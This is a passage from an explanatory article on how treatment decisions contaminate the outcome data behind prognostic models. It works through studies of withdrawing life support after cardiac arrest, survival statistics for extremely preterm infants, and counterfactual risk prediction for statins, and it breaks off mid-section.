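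Doctors who see the new test's results may also act on them, and so help bring about the outcomes used to judge the test. The usual remedy is to hide the results from the treating doctors, but only 9 of 73 studies in one review reported doing so. Hiding them is sometimes unethical, since an EEG can reveal seizures that need treatment. Once hospitals adopt the new test, developers who train an algorithm on its results and the recorded outcomes build the same errors into the algorithm.

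Doctors' experience is skewed in the same way. They regularly meet patients who survived with severe disabilities after an overly hopeful forecast, but never the patients who would have recovered if treatment had continued. Mertens and colleagues worry that this could make doctors increasingly pessimistic.

The direct way to check a poor prognosis is to continue treatment and wait. Mertens and colleagues do not recommend this as an experiment, because it could leave patients in a condition they would never have accepted. They suggest that researchers adjust for the known errors of older tests, hide new test results where possible, and exclude patients whose doctors used those results. Ideally, developers would not train models on outcomes influenced by current tests. Since that could leave too little data, Mertens and colleagues suggest working with countries where withdrawal is rare.

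The argument shows that errors can stay hidden, but not how many there are, and most published studies give little help in estimating the number. The 2026 review *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors*, by Khaliq, Pomar Forero and colleagues, examined 221 studies of prognostic tests published through 2022. About half (109) mentioned self-fulfilling prophecy, and 43 described a way to reduce it. Of the 139 studies that reported mortality, only 43 reported how patients had died.

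Of the 221 studies, just 27 reported how often doctors withdrew treatment, and only one excluded the test under study from those decisions. In 25 studies, the treating team did not know the test results. Readers of most of the others cannot work out how much the reported accuracy depends on withdrawal.

### Matching patients across countries

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, used the difference between countries to estimate what would have happened without withdrawal. They began with TTM and TTM2, two large international trials of temperature control after cardiac arrest whose protocols allowed withdrawal after a formal prognosis. In these trials, doctors withdrew treatment from 497 patients more than 72 hours after the arrest (median 143 hours, or about six days), wholly or partly because they expected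 a poor neurological outcome. The study excluded withdrawals made earlier or purely for other reasons, such as organ failure.

The controls were 975 patients from the Korean registry KORHN and 245 from the Italian study ProNeCA, two observational studies with little or no withdrawal. As in the head injury study, the researchers estimated a propensity score for each patient, this time from age, sex, the circumstances of the arrest, the time until the heart restarted and the number of European criteria met. They paired each patient whose treatment was withdrawn with a control who had a similar score and met the same number of criteria. The outcome was independence in basic daily activities after six months.

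| Patients | Controls from | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome in controls | Controls alive with a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two criteria | Korea | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 20 (15%) |
| At least two criteria | Italy | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 17 (25%) |
| All matched patients | Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| All matched patients | Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

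Of the 497 patients, 303 (61%) met at least two criteria. The results for this group support the guidelines. No matched control with two criteria recovered well, and neither did any of the 413 such patients in the full Korean and Italian groups, although the true rate of good recovery could still be as high as about 0.7%. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that with continued treatment, 23% of the 303 would have survived, but with severe disability.

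The figures for everyone else are harder to interpret because the abstract and the results apply them to different groups. In the abstract, 18–26% is the share of controls with an indeterminate prognosis (at most one criterion met) who had a good outcome. In the results and tables, the same percentages are for all matched controls, including those who met two or more criteria, none of whom had a good outcome.

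The tables allow a rough correction. About 150 of the 298 Korean controls and 72 of the 166 Italian controls met at least two criteria, leaving about 148 Korean and 94 Italian controls with an indeterminate prognosis. All the good outcomes occurred in these patients, so their rates of good outcome were about 37% (55 of 148) and 46% (43 of 94), roughly twice what a reader would infer from the abstract.

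The study's main estimate of the harm has the same problem. Lagebrant and colleagues weighted the controls' results to reflect all the patients who had treatment withdrawn, and concluded that 85 to 88 of them (17–18%) might have had a good outcome. The abstract again applies this percentage to patients with an indeterminate prognosis. If all those recoveries were among the 194 patients who had not met two criteria, about 45% of that group would have recovered.

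These rates may be too high, however. A patient whose treatment doctors withdraw on the sixth day is still unconscious that day. The matching variables did not include whether the control was also still unconscious by then, so some controls may have woken on the third or fourth day.

The Korean data suggest that many did. Of the 975 Korean patients available for matching, 35% had a good outcome, compared with 16% in the validation study from the same registry, which included only patients still unconscious on the fourth day. The results by timing also suggest this. For withdrawals after the median of 143 hours, 23–30% of matched controls had a good outcome, compared with 10–15% for earlier withdrawals. Patients whose treatment was withdrawn late met two criteria less often, which may explain the difference, but nearly a week of coma should make recovery less likely, and the matching did not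 account for it.

Other differences could bias the comparison in either direction. The patients whose life support was withdrawn had taken part in trials, while the controls came from routine care and their arrests less often had a cardiac cause. Korean and Italian doctors may also treat a patient less intensively once they expect a poor outcome, even if they never withdraw life support. The researchers found Korean matches for only 60% of the patients and Italian matches for 33%. Few controls had high propensity scores, so the positivity condition was weakest for the patients whose life support doctors were most likely to withdraw.

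Those patients also seem to have had the lowest chance of a good outcome without withdrawal. Among Korean controls, 27 of 90 with a propensity score up to 30% had a good outcome, compared with 1 of 38 with a score above 70%.

Even if the estimate of 88 lost recoveries is right, the distortion across the trials as a whole is modest. Of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, 1,290 (47%) had a good outcome, and another 88 would raise that to 50%. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched all eligible patients across the countries, whether or not doctors had withdrawn treatment, 31–32% had a good outcome in both groups. Other differences between the groups could easily hide a loss of three percentage points. For a prognostic model, though, the average distortion matters less than which patients have contaminated labels. Here those labels are concentrated among patients with an indeterminate prognosis,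 for whom doctors most need a reliable estimate.

### Thirty-eight experts and 1,431 deaths

Researchers can ask specialists what would have happened to the patients who died, instead of looking for similar patients. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, a study of 2,391 comatose patients treated at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. They counted the outcome as good for the 620 patients who regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a known poor outcome, either brain death or discharge without regaining consciousness.

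That left 1,431 deaths, 60% of the total, in which Elmer and colleagues were unsure how the patient would have fared with continued treatment. In 867 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 patients had died of organ failure or another arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis. If all 1,431 had recovered, the rate of good outcomes would have been 86% instead of 26%, a range too wide to be useful.

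The researchers recruited 38 specialists from several countries and presented the cases, with brain scans and EEG recordings, to three or four of them at a time by video. The specialists could ask questions, and then each independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, on a seven-step scale from no chance to more than 50%. The work took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates.

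| Chance of recovery | No expert put it this high | Experts disagreed | Every expert put it at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

Elmer and colleagues emphasise that in 913 cases (63.8%) at least one expert saw a chance of 1% or more. This figure depends heavily on the size of the panel. If each expert gave such an estimate in a random 30% of cases, at least one member of a panel of three would do so in 66% of cases. The 227 cases in which every expert gave such an estimate are stronger evidence, since under the same assumption all three would do so in only about 3% of cases. Even so, the typical estimate was below 1%.

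The experts disagreed widely in 271 cases (18.9%), giving answers at least three steps apart on the scale, such as below 1% and between 10% and 25%. But when experts rated 34 cases again at least a year later, without being told that these were repeats, their answers usually matched their own earlier ones.

Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was the highest on the scale, and no expert put the chance of recovery at 25% or lower. The experts could evidently recognise patients with good prospects, but this does not show that they could tell a 1% chance from a 10% one, as most of the other cases required.

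The experts knew that each of the 1,431 patients had died and how, which may have made recovery seem less likely. They had also learned to predict outcomes under the conditions that Mertens and colleagues describe, without feedback when they wrongly predicted a poor outcome. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they shared its habits or because they knew its patients better. Elmer and colleagues suggest that prognostic models could incorporate such judgments, but any bias in the judgments would then carry over to the models.

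### Whether the two studies conflict

Lagebrant and colleagues found a negligible risk for most of their patients, while Elmer and colleagues report possible recovery in nearly two-thirds of theirs. Much of this contrast comes from what they measured. Even if each of the 133 matched controls had a 1% chance of recovery, it could easily happen that none recovered. Elmer and colleagues also did not sort their patients by the European criteria, so the 913 cases may include few patients who met two of them.

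The patients also differed. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons in Pittsburgh took place within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Lagebrant and colleagues excluded patients if doctors had withdrawn their treatment in the first 72 hours. The Pittsburgh definition of a good outcome was also broader, because it included patients who left hospital conscious but severely disabled (CPC 3). Elmer and colleagues chose it because most such patients improve over the following months.

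The studies do seem to conflict over how many patients would have recovered, but the experts' estimates are the lower ones. If the most optimistic expert was right in every case, we can assign a full 1% chance of recovery to the 518 patients rated below 1%, 5% to the next 470 and 10% to the next 240, and assume that half of the remaining 203 would have recovered. This gives about 154 recoveries, or 11% of the 1,431 patients. Lagebrant and colleagues estimated 17–18%, using a stricter definition of recovery.

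Some of the gap must come from the patients who died of organ failure in Pittsburgh, whose prospects were poor regardless of brain injury. The rest could be because the Korean and Italian controls were too healthy, the experts were too pessimistic, or both. Neither study can settle this, because neither has outcomes under continued treatment for the patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

A developer can label a death as a poor neurological outcome with little risk if the patient was still unconscious after 72 hours and met two criteria. For patients who did not meet them, that label is a guess, and the evidence does not support replacing it with any single number.

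### Patients who wake late

Some withdrawals happen before patients have had time to wake. A quarter of the Pittsburgh patients with good outcomes regained consciousness more than 91 hours after the arrest. In a Paris registry, 56 of 194 patients who woke did so more than 48 hours after doctors stopped their sedation (Paul, Bougouin and colleagues, 2016, congress abstract in *ESICM LIVES 2016*). Such figures probably understate how often people wake late, since patients can only wake late if doctors are still treating them.

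Patients who wake late can still recover well. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (2026) reports that 74.3% of patients who were comatose at 72 hours but woke later had good neurological function after six months. They tended to have intact corneal reflexes and NSE levels below 90 µg/L. This percentage includes only patients who woke, so a family cannot use it to estimate how likely a comatose relative is to wake.

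The chances of recovery fall with time. Benghanem and colleagues describe patients who woke 12 to 25 days after the arrest, but they consider a good recovery rare after more than 14 days. Patients who stay in a coma longer also seem more likely to have lasting cognitive problems. If a patient is still in a coma or vegetative state after 25 days, with no other explanation, recovery becomes much less likely.

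Some direct evidence comes from the Berlin hospital, where doctors usually observed patients for at least seven days before considering withdrawal. In what Doerrfuss and colleagues call a relevant subset of patients with poor findings, the doctors continued treatment even then. These patients left the hospital in a coma or vegetative state, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery. Doerrfuss and colleagues take this as a sign that their prognostic method carries a low risk of self-fulfilling prophecy.

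The follow-up is good evidence against late recovery in patients who are still unconscious when they leave hospital after a cautious prognosis. It is less informative about withdrawal on the second or third day, when many patients who will eventually recover have not yet woken.

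## Extremely preterm infants: survival rates that depend on whether treatment was tried

When a baby is born four months early, doctors and parents usually have to decide about treatment before the birth or within minutes of it, whereas after a cardiac arrest doctors can wait for days before deciding whether to continue treatment. Without treatment, the baby dies within a day. Researchers who know which babies were treated can calculate survival with and without the untreated ones, so the effect of the decision on the data is easier to see than in brain injury.

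Gestational age is the length of the pregnancy in weeks and days, counted from the mother's last period and usually checked by ultrasound. A full-term pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks, and a birth before 28 weeks is extremely preterm. "22 weeks" means 22 weeks and 0 days through 22 weeks and 6 days.

Active treatment means trying to keep the infant alive after birth, for example with a breathing tube, a ventilator, chest compressions or surfactant (a substance that helps the lungs stay open). The alternative is comfort care, which aims to spare the infant pain and keep it with its mother.

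### Two survival rates for the same infants

*Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) covers 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks at 24 American hospitals between 2006 and 2011. Doctors gave active treatment to 4,329 of them, and the other 658 all died within 24 hours.

| Gestational age | Received active treatment | Survival, all infants | Survival, treated infants |
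|---|---|---|---|
| 22 weeks | 22.1% | 5.1% | 23.1% |
| 23 weeks | 71.8% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| 24 weeks | 97.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| 25 weeks | 99.6% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 26 weeks | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% |

The survival rate for all infants is roughly the share who received treatment multiplied by the survival rate among treated infants. At 22 weeks, this is 0.221 × 0.231 = 0.051, or 5.1%. This is the mixture formula again, with a second term of zero because no untreated infant survived.

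Parents expecting a birth at 22 weeks could therefore hear that the chance of survival is either 5% or 23%. The 5% figure is low mainly because doctors treated fewer than a quarter of these infants. Rysavy and colleagues warn that such a figure may seem to support leaving the next infant untreated as well.

Whether infants born at 22 weeks were treated depended heavily on the hospital. Four of the 24 hospitals treated none of them, while five treated every infant in the study born at 22 to 26 weeks. After adjustment for maternal and infant characteristics, the hospital accounted for 71% of the variation in treatment at 22 weeks. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from hospital policy and how much from families' wishes.

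To measure how hospitals' treatment rates affected survival, the researchers fitted two models to the infants born at 22 or 23 weeks. Both adjusted for birth weight, sex and other characteristics, but only one included the hospital's treatment rate. Differences between hospitals made up 13% of the variation in survival in the model without that rate and 3% in the model with it. Treatment rates therefore explained 78% of the variation between hospitals (calculated before rounding). They explained 22% at 24 weeks and practically none at 25 and 26 weeks, when nearly every infant received treatment. Even at 22 and 23 weeks, most of the variation in survival was between infants in the same hospital.

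Doctors also treated more infants born in the last two days of week 22 or 23 than infants born earlier in the same week. Estimates of gestational age are usually uncertain by at least five days, so some of these infants were probably no more mature than the others. Rysavy and colleagues suggest that doctors and families "round up" gestational age to the next week.

Treatment rates also varied widely in Australian data. *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants* covers 1,285 live births at 22 to 25 weeks in New South Wales between 2011 and 2019. The share of infants treated ranged from 54.9% to 83.5% across health districts. One-year survival was 44.9% for all infants and 64.4% for treated ones.

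### A calculator built on treated infants

A model for preterm infants can leave untreated patients out of its training data, as the max-ICH score for brain haemorrhage does. The best-known example is the online calculator of the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), an American government research institute. *Opportunities and Challenges of Prognostic Models for Extremely Preterm Infants* cites a count of 144 models that predict death in these infants, and the NICHD calculator is one of the few in use.

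The original calculator used data on births from 1998 to 2003. In 2020 its developers rebuilt it with data on 4,176 actively treated infants born at 22 to 25 weeks between 2006 and 2012. The rebuilt version uses five predictors: gestational age in completed weeks, birth weight, sex, whether the infant is a single baby or a twin or triplet, and whether the mother received steroids before the birth to help the infant mature.

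The developers tested the new model on treated infants from a network of 637 American hospitals. The AUC was 0.74 for 45,179 infants from the same years and 0.73 for 25,969 born between 2013 and 2016. Hospital of birth and gestational age each contributed about 20% of the prediction of survival, and the other factors together contributed 60%. According to NICHD's *About the Data*, the calculator therefore shows the range of outcomes across hospitals. It also gives separate results for treated infants and for all infants.

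NICHD's figures show how many infants actually received treatment at each level of predicted survival:

| Predicted survival with treatment | Infants | Treated | Survivors among treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 63 | 0 | none treated |
| 6–10% | 284 | 6 | 0 |
| 11–20% | 282 | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| 21–40% | 596 | 523 | 155 (30%) |
| 41–60% | 988 | 976 | 478 (49%) |
| Over 60% | 2,580 | 2,578 | 1,999 (78%) |

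For infants whom doctors usually treated, the predictions agree well with what happened. The lowest predictions may be right, but there is almost no data to test them, because doctors treated only 6 of the 347 infants with a predicted survival of 10% or less. This comes close to violating the positivity condition. With no survivors among six infants, the true survival rate could still be as high as 39%. For the smallest and least mature infants, the calculator extrapolates from larger and more mature ones.

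### What the correction leaves in the data

Even when many infants are treated, they may differ from the untreated ones. In the study by Rysavy and colleagues, 27.8% of treated infants born at 22 weeks had been exposed to steroids before birth, compared with 4.7% of untreated infants. The treated infants were also slightly heavier and more often delivered by caesarean section. But 84% of each group scored very low for their condition one minute after birth. At 24 weeks, 88% of the few untreated infants scored that low, compared with 57% of the treated. This suggests that at 24 weeks doctors mainly withheld treatment from infants who were visibly in poor condition, while at 22 weeks the hospital's usual practice mattered more.

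The calculator accounts for steroids and birth weight, but not for other care before birth. An obstetric team that expects the newborn to be treated can give steroids, arrange a transfer to a specialist hospital and consider a caesarean. The survival rate of treated infants therefore depends partly on preparations that an untreated infant may not have had. That rate may overestimate the chances of an infant whose doctors decide on treatment only after the birth.

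Rysavy and colleagues counted an infant as treated if doctors had started treatment, even if they withdrew it days later. The calculator uses essentially the same definition, so it estimates survival once doctors start treatment rather than survival if they continue it, and its data can still contain contaminated labels.

### What happened when doctors treated more babies at 22 weeks

A change in British guidance provides a test of whether untreated infants would have done much worse than treated ones. Until October 2019, the British Association of Perinatal Medicine advised against resuscitating babies born at 22 weeks. It then began to allow treatment after a risk assessment and a discussion with the parents. Smith, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of national guidance on survival for babies born at 22 weeks’*, compared births in England and Wales in the two years before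 and the two years after the change. They counted babies as treated if they received breathing support after birth.

| Babies at 22 weeks | 2018–19 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Alive when care in labour began | 524 | 477 |
| Treated | 59 (11.3%) | 183 (38.4%) |
| Survived to discharge | 13 (2.5%) | 39 (8.2%) |
| Survival among treated babies | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Died after admission to a neonatal unit | 26 | 95 |

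Overall survival more than tripled while survival among treated babies hardly moved. Almost the whole increase came from treating more babies.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often babies whom doctors would previously have left untreated survive with treatment. Treatment rose by 27.1 percentage points and survival by 5.7 points. If nothing else affecting survival changed, 5.7 / 27.1, or 21%, of the additional treated babies survived, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Hospital records normally lack this quantity, P(Y₁ = 1 | T = 0, x), but the estimate applies only to the babies whose treatment depended on the change in guidance.

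However, the share of these births in hospitals with the highest level of neonatal intensive care rose from 46% to 62%, and among babies admitted to neonatal units, the share whose mothers had received steroids rose from 59% to 76%. Both changes could have improved survival, in which case 21% is too high. But the treated babies also became smaller and less mature, and the share under 500 grams rose from 46% to 64%. Better care may have offset these babies' poorer prospects. Smith and colleagues also expect results to improve as doctors gain experience.

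Smith and colleagues counted all babies alive at the start of labour care because live births are a less reliable basis for comparison. Staff differ in whether they record a baby with brief signs of life as a live birth or a stillbirth. After the guidance changed, the share recorded as live births rose from 56% to 67%, and they think the change in the treatment threshold probably influenced this. Treatment policy can therefore affect which babies enter a dataset of live births, as well as what happens to them.

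In the United States, professional organisations changed their advice between 2014 and 2016. *Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Resource Use for Infants at 22 Weeks’ Gestation* reports that treatment at 22 weeks became more common between 2014 and 2019, and that about 30% of treated infants survive. Across countries, survival among all live births at 22 weeks ranges from 3.7% to 56.7%, according to *Risk factors of early mortality within 72 hours of birth in neonates*. That range reflects differences in how often doctors try treatment, how well it works and which babies are counted as live births.

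### Better care for infants who were already receiving treatment

Survival can also rise sharply with no change in how often doctors try treatment. *Enhanced Survival of 22–25 Week Preterm Infants After Proactive Care Implementation* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) described a new protocol at a Seoul hospital that combined intensive care for high-risk mothers, prompt resuscitation and minimal handling of the infant. Mortality fell from 54.4% of 125 infants born between 2013 and 2019 to 24.3% of 37 born between 2020 and 2022.

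The data cannot show that the hospital had begun to treat infants whom it used to leave untreated, although the title might suggest this. Doctors put a breathing tube into 99% of the infants in the earlier period and 92% in the later one, and gave surfactant to every infant in both periods. The study also excluded infants who died in the first 12 hours, which would remove most of those who received only comfort care.

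The fall in mortality must therefore come from better care, a change in the mix of infants or chance. Care before birth improved, as the share of mothers who received steroids rose from 77% to 97%. But the share of infants who were unusually small for their gestational age fell from 15% to 3%, which would also favour survival. The odds of death were still about two-thirds lower under the protocol after adjustment for gestational age and several measures of the infants' condition, though the confidence interval ran from 9% to 88% lower. The adjustment did not include size for gestational age.

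Rysavy and colleagues had already found that risk-adjusted survival ranged from 42.4% to 69.9% among hospitals that treated every infant born at 24 weeks. An infant's chance of survival with treatment therefore depends on the hospital, and a national average may be far off for a particular family.

### Survivors at 21 weeks

Some hospitals now treat infants whom most models leave out. The study by Rysavy and colleagues included 129 infants born before 22 weeks. Doctors treated two of them, and all 129 died within 12 hours. A model trained on those records would have predicted no survival at 21 weeks, even though only two of the infants had been treated.

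*Outcomes of Infants Born at 21 Weeks’ Gestational Age* (Hyland, Mat and colleagues, 2025) reports on all 22 infants born alive at that age at the University of Iowa between January 2010 and February 2025. Doctors tried to resuscitate 17 of them. Six went home, one was still in hospital when the study ended and ten died. All three infants treated before 2020 died, so the survivors all came from the 14 treated since.

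Six out of 17 is 35%, but with so few infants the true rate could be from about 14% to 62%. Iowa is also an unusually successful centre. Of the 62 infants resuscitated there at 22 weeks between 2014 and 2024, 41 (66%) survived, compared with 21% in England and Wales. The doctors did not offer resuscitation to infants with major malformations, and they discussed each case with the parents. The series shows that survival at 21 weeks is possible, but another hospital could not expect the same rate.

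The hospital also recorded 230 stillbirths at 21 weeks in the same period. Some of these may have been live births, because Hyland and colleagues cannot be sure that staff checked every newborn for a heartbeat. The hospital recorded 6 live births in the ten years to 2019 and 16 in the next five, possibly because staff had less reason to look for signs of life before resuscitation was an option. Missed live births would make the survival rate among live births too high, but they wouldn't affect the 35%, which counts only infants whom doctors tried to resuscitate.

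The Iowa records also show how later decisions affect the data. Seven treated infants died in intensive care, six of them after doctors switched to comfort care. Four of the six were very unstable and had been found to have bleeding in the brain, and the other two had long periods of low oxygen within hours of birth. These six may well have been beyond saving, but a dataset that recorded only treatment at birth and death before discharge would count all seven deaths as treatment failures.

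### The 2025 tool for England and Wales

*Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool for extremely preterm infants* (Kwok, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used data on 25,902 infants born at 23 to 27 weeks and admitted to neonatal units in England and Wales between 2010 and 2020. It compared nine machine-learning methods, which had AUCs between 0.718 and 0.757 on infants born from 2018 onwards. The team chose logistic regression (AUC 0.746) for their online tool because doctors know it and can interpret it more easily.

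The tool predicts death before discharge from the neonatal unit. Its data include only infants who reached a unit, so they exclude most infants who received comfort care from birth, as well as all infants who died in the delivery room despite treatment. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the delivery room deaths may make the predicted risk too low for the least mature infants.

In the figures from Smith and colleagues, 576 babies born at 23 weeks in 2018–19 received treatment, but only 504 reached a neonatal unit. Survival was 45.8% among the babies admitted and 40.1% among all those treated. The 40.1% figure is the relevant one for parents deciding before the birth.

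The tool accounts for care before birth by including steroids and whether the hospital has a top-level neonatal intensive care unit. It also shows how the prediction would change if either factor were different. For a boy born at 24 weeks weighing 600 grams, with no steroids and no such unit, the predicted risk of death is 70%. With a full course of steroids and a hospital that has the unit, it falls to 45%.

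Better preparation probably explains some of the 25-point difference. But mothers who receive a full course of steroids also have more time before the birth, and often a team that plans to treat the baby. The model cannot separate these influences. The test on later births also provided little check on the 70% figure, because only 5 of those 6,496 infants had a record of no steroids, compared with almost 10% of the infants used to build the model. Kwok and colleagues say that the tool's explanations still need to be assessed from a causal point of view.

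The tool does not correct for later withdrawal of treatment. Kwok and colleagues also tested it on 1,051 infants from a trial in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Canada, and found that it overestimated their risk of death. All were receiving breathing support when they joined the trial, so their doctors had already committed to treating them. Fewer withdrawals in those hospitals could explain part of the overestimate, but so could better care or the trial's selection of patients.

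The evaluation of the tool's usefulness has the same weakness. Kwok and colleagues used decision curve analysis, which here assumes that doctors give comfort care to every infant whose predicted risk of death is above a chosen threshold. The tool's score rises for each infant above the threshold who died and falls for each who survived. By this measure, the tool was useful at thresholds from 10% to 70%, although at 10% doctors would give comfort care to infants with almost a 90% chance of survival, which few would accept. At any threshold, deaths that doctors hastened by withdrawing treatment also raise the score. Kwok and colleagues want further studies, including studies of how the tool affects real decisions, before hospitals use it.

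### Reasons for caution about treating every infant

Deciding whether to treat takes more than an accurate survival rate, because many survivors have lasting disabilities. Rysavy and colleagues assessed the children at about a year and a half to two years, counted from their due date. Severe impairments included very low scores on tests of thinking or movement, blindness in both eyes and severe cerebral palsy. Of the treated infants born at 22 weeks, 23.1% survived, 15.4% survived without severe impairment, and 9.0% survived without moderate or severe impairment. About two-thirds of the survivors therefore had no severe impairment, and about four in ten had no moderate or severe impairment.

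NICHD reports a similar pattern by predicted survival. Among children whose predicted chance of survival had been over 80%, 21% had moderate to severe impairment, compared with 52% of those whose predicted chance had been 21% to 40%. In a later American study described in 2 Minute Medicine's *trends in morbidity and mortality of extremely preterm infants*, 21.2% of the survivors followed to age two had severe impairment, and 49.9% had returned to hospital.

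Tests at such a young age do not fully predict how a child will develop. In the Iowa series, only four of the children who had gone home were more than six months past their due date when the study ended. Three had developmental delays, and two of these had cerebral palsy. The fourth, the only one older than two, was developing normally.

Treatment is a burden, including for infants who die. The seven Iowa infants who were alive at the end of the study had spent a median of 76 days on a ventilator with a breathing tube. Those who went home left after about six months, all on oxygen. In England and Wales, the change in guidance led to 26 more survivors at 22 weeks over two years, but also 69 more deaths after admission to intensive care. Days of neonatal care for babies born at 22 weeks rose from 2,535 to 6,840. Half of the babies who died had received at least four days of care, and a quarter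 at least 11 days.

Two couples who hear the same survival rate may reasonably make different choices because they weigh the chance of life differently against the risk of disability and a painful death. Hyland and colleagues note that families and clinicians often disagree about what counts as a good outcome. They consider resuscitation at 21 weeks ethically permissible in experienced centres that decide with the parents, and they supported parents who chose comfort care. A hospital where many well-informed parents decline treatment would have low overall survival even if its doctors never misjudged a prognosis.

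Smith and colleagues point out that starting treatment gives doctors time to see how a baby responds, and that doctors can still change to comfort care if survival becomes unlikely. They want researchers to find signs in the first days and weeks that reliably predict death, so that fewer babies go through long intensive care and then die. The labels in that data would again be contaminated if, as in Iowa, most deaths in intensive care follow a change to comfort care.

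## Statins and heart disease: estimating risk under a chosen treatment

When British guidance on births at 22 weeks changed, researchers could compare similar groups of babies that doctors had treated at different rates. Most datasets contain no such change, so researchers have to estimate from ordinary records how people would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. Much of the work on this concerns statins, which lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks and strokes. Doctors prescribe statins to people at high risk, so they need to know a person's risk without the drug. The data are unusually good because general practice databases cover millions of people and include their prescriptions, and randomised trials have measured how much statins help.

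### Why ordinary models understate untreated risk

British doctors use a formula called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and guidelines recommend statins if the risk is 10% or more. Its developers excluded people who already took statins, but others started during the ten years. Statins prevented heart attacks in some of them, and in the data they look like untreated people who stayed healthy. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) warns that a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people started treatment later. Pneumonia patients with asthma also appeared to be at low risk because of the treatment they received.

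Patients often start statins during follow-up. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, followed 1,678,727 English patients for a median of 8.9 years, and 237,806 of them (14%) began taking statins.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men of the same age, 10% of those with normal cholesterol and 20% of those with high cholesterol would have a heart attack within ten years if none took statins. Statins cut each risk by a quarter. Doctors prescribe them to 20% of the men with normal cholesterol and 80% of the men with high cholesterol.

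| Cholesterol | Men | On statins | Heart attacks on statins | Not on statins | Heart attacks without statins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 600 | 120 | 9 | 480 | 48 |
| High | 400 | 320 | 48 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 440 | 57 | 560 | 64 |

If nobody had taken statins, 60 men with normal cholesterol and 80 with high cholesterol would have had a heart attack, a risk of 14%. A model that uses only age and sex, ignoring statins, would estimate the risk at 12.1% (121 of 1,000). Dropping the treated men makes the error worse, because most of the remaining men have normal cholesterol, and their overall risk is 11.4% (64 of 560). Adding statin use as a predictor gives 11.4% for men who do not take the drug and 13.0% for men who do, which wrongly implies that statins increase the risk of a heart attack.

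Here the developer could solve the problem by adding cholesterol to the model, since the untreated men in each row have the correct risk. In real data, doctors usually have reasons for prescribing that the model leaves out. The PREDICT model, built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes blood pressure medication as a predictor. For a woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of heart disease or stroke of 11%. For the same woman without the medication, it gives 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues think the most likely reason is that doctors prescribed the medication to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. Restricting the data to people who were not taking the medication would also have given about 8%.

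Adding predictors can also make the estimates worse if treatment or behaviour has already affected those predictors. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19 than non-smokers, probably because the model also included lung diseases that smoking causes. According to van Geloven and colleagues, French policy-makers almost excluded smokers from protective measures because of this finding, although the study's researchers had warned against interpreting it as an effect of smoking.

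Developers rarely state which treatment a predicted risk assumes. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. All 58 studies used only patients who had been put on the machine, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to say in advance which decision a model should support and to predict the risk under each option. Otherwise, the 12.1%, 11.4% and 14% in the example could all be called "ten-year risk".

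### The target and its three conditions

Let T be 1 if a person takes statins and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the person has a heart attack. As before, Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. For a chosen treatment value t, the target is

P(Yₜ = 1 | x)

This is the risk among people with features x if everyone's treatment were set to t. For statins, the usual choice is t = 0. For life support, the choice is t = 1, where T = 1 means that doctors continue treatment.

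Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, distinguish the features that a doctor enters into the finished model from the longer list that developers need to correct the training data. Call the short list x and the long one w, which includes everything in x. In the example, x is age and sex, and w adds cholesterol. The target can be estimated from ordinary records under three conditions:

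| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | For people who received treatment t, the recorded outcome is the one that setting treatment to t would have produced | If T = t, then Y = Yₜ |
| No unmeasured confounding | The data contain every factor that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome | Yₜ is independent of T, given w |
| Positivity | Every type of patient has some chance of receiving treatment t | P(T = t given w) > 0 for every w that occurs |

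Consistency fails if one entry in the records covers different treatments, as when "on statins" includes both people who take a tablet every day and people who never open the packet. Researchers can check for failures of positivity by looking for types of patient who never received the treatment. They cannot check for unmeasured confounding in the same way, because the confounder is missing from the data.

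### Outcome modelling, weighting and a combination of the two

Outcome modelling uses the people who received treatment t to learn how risk depends on w, and then predicts the risk for everyone, including those who received something else:

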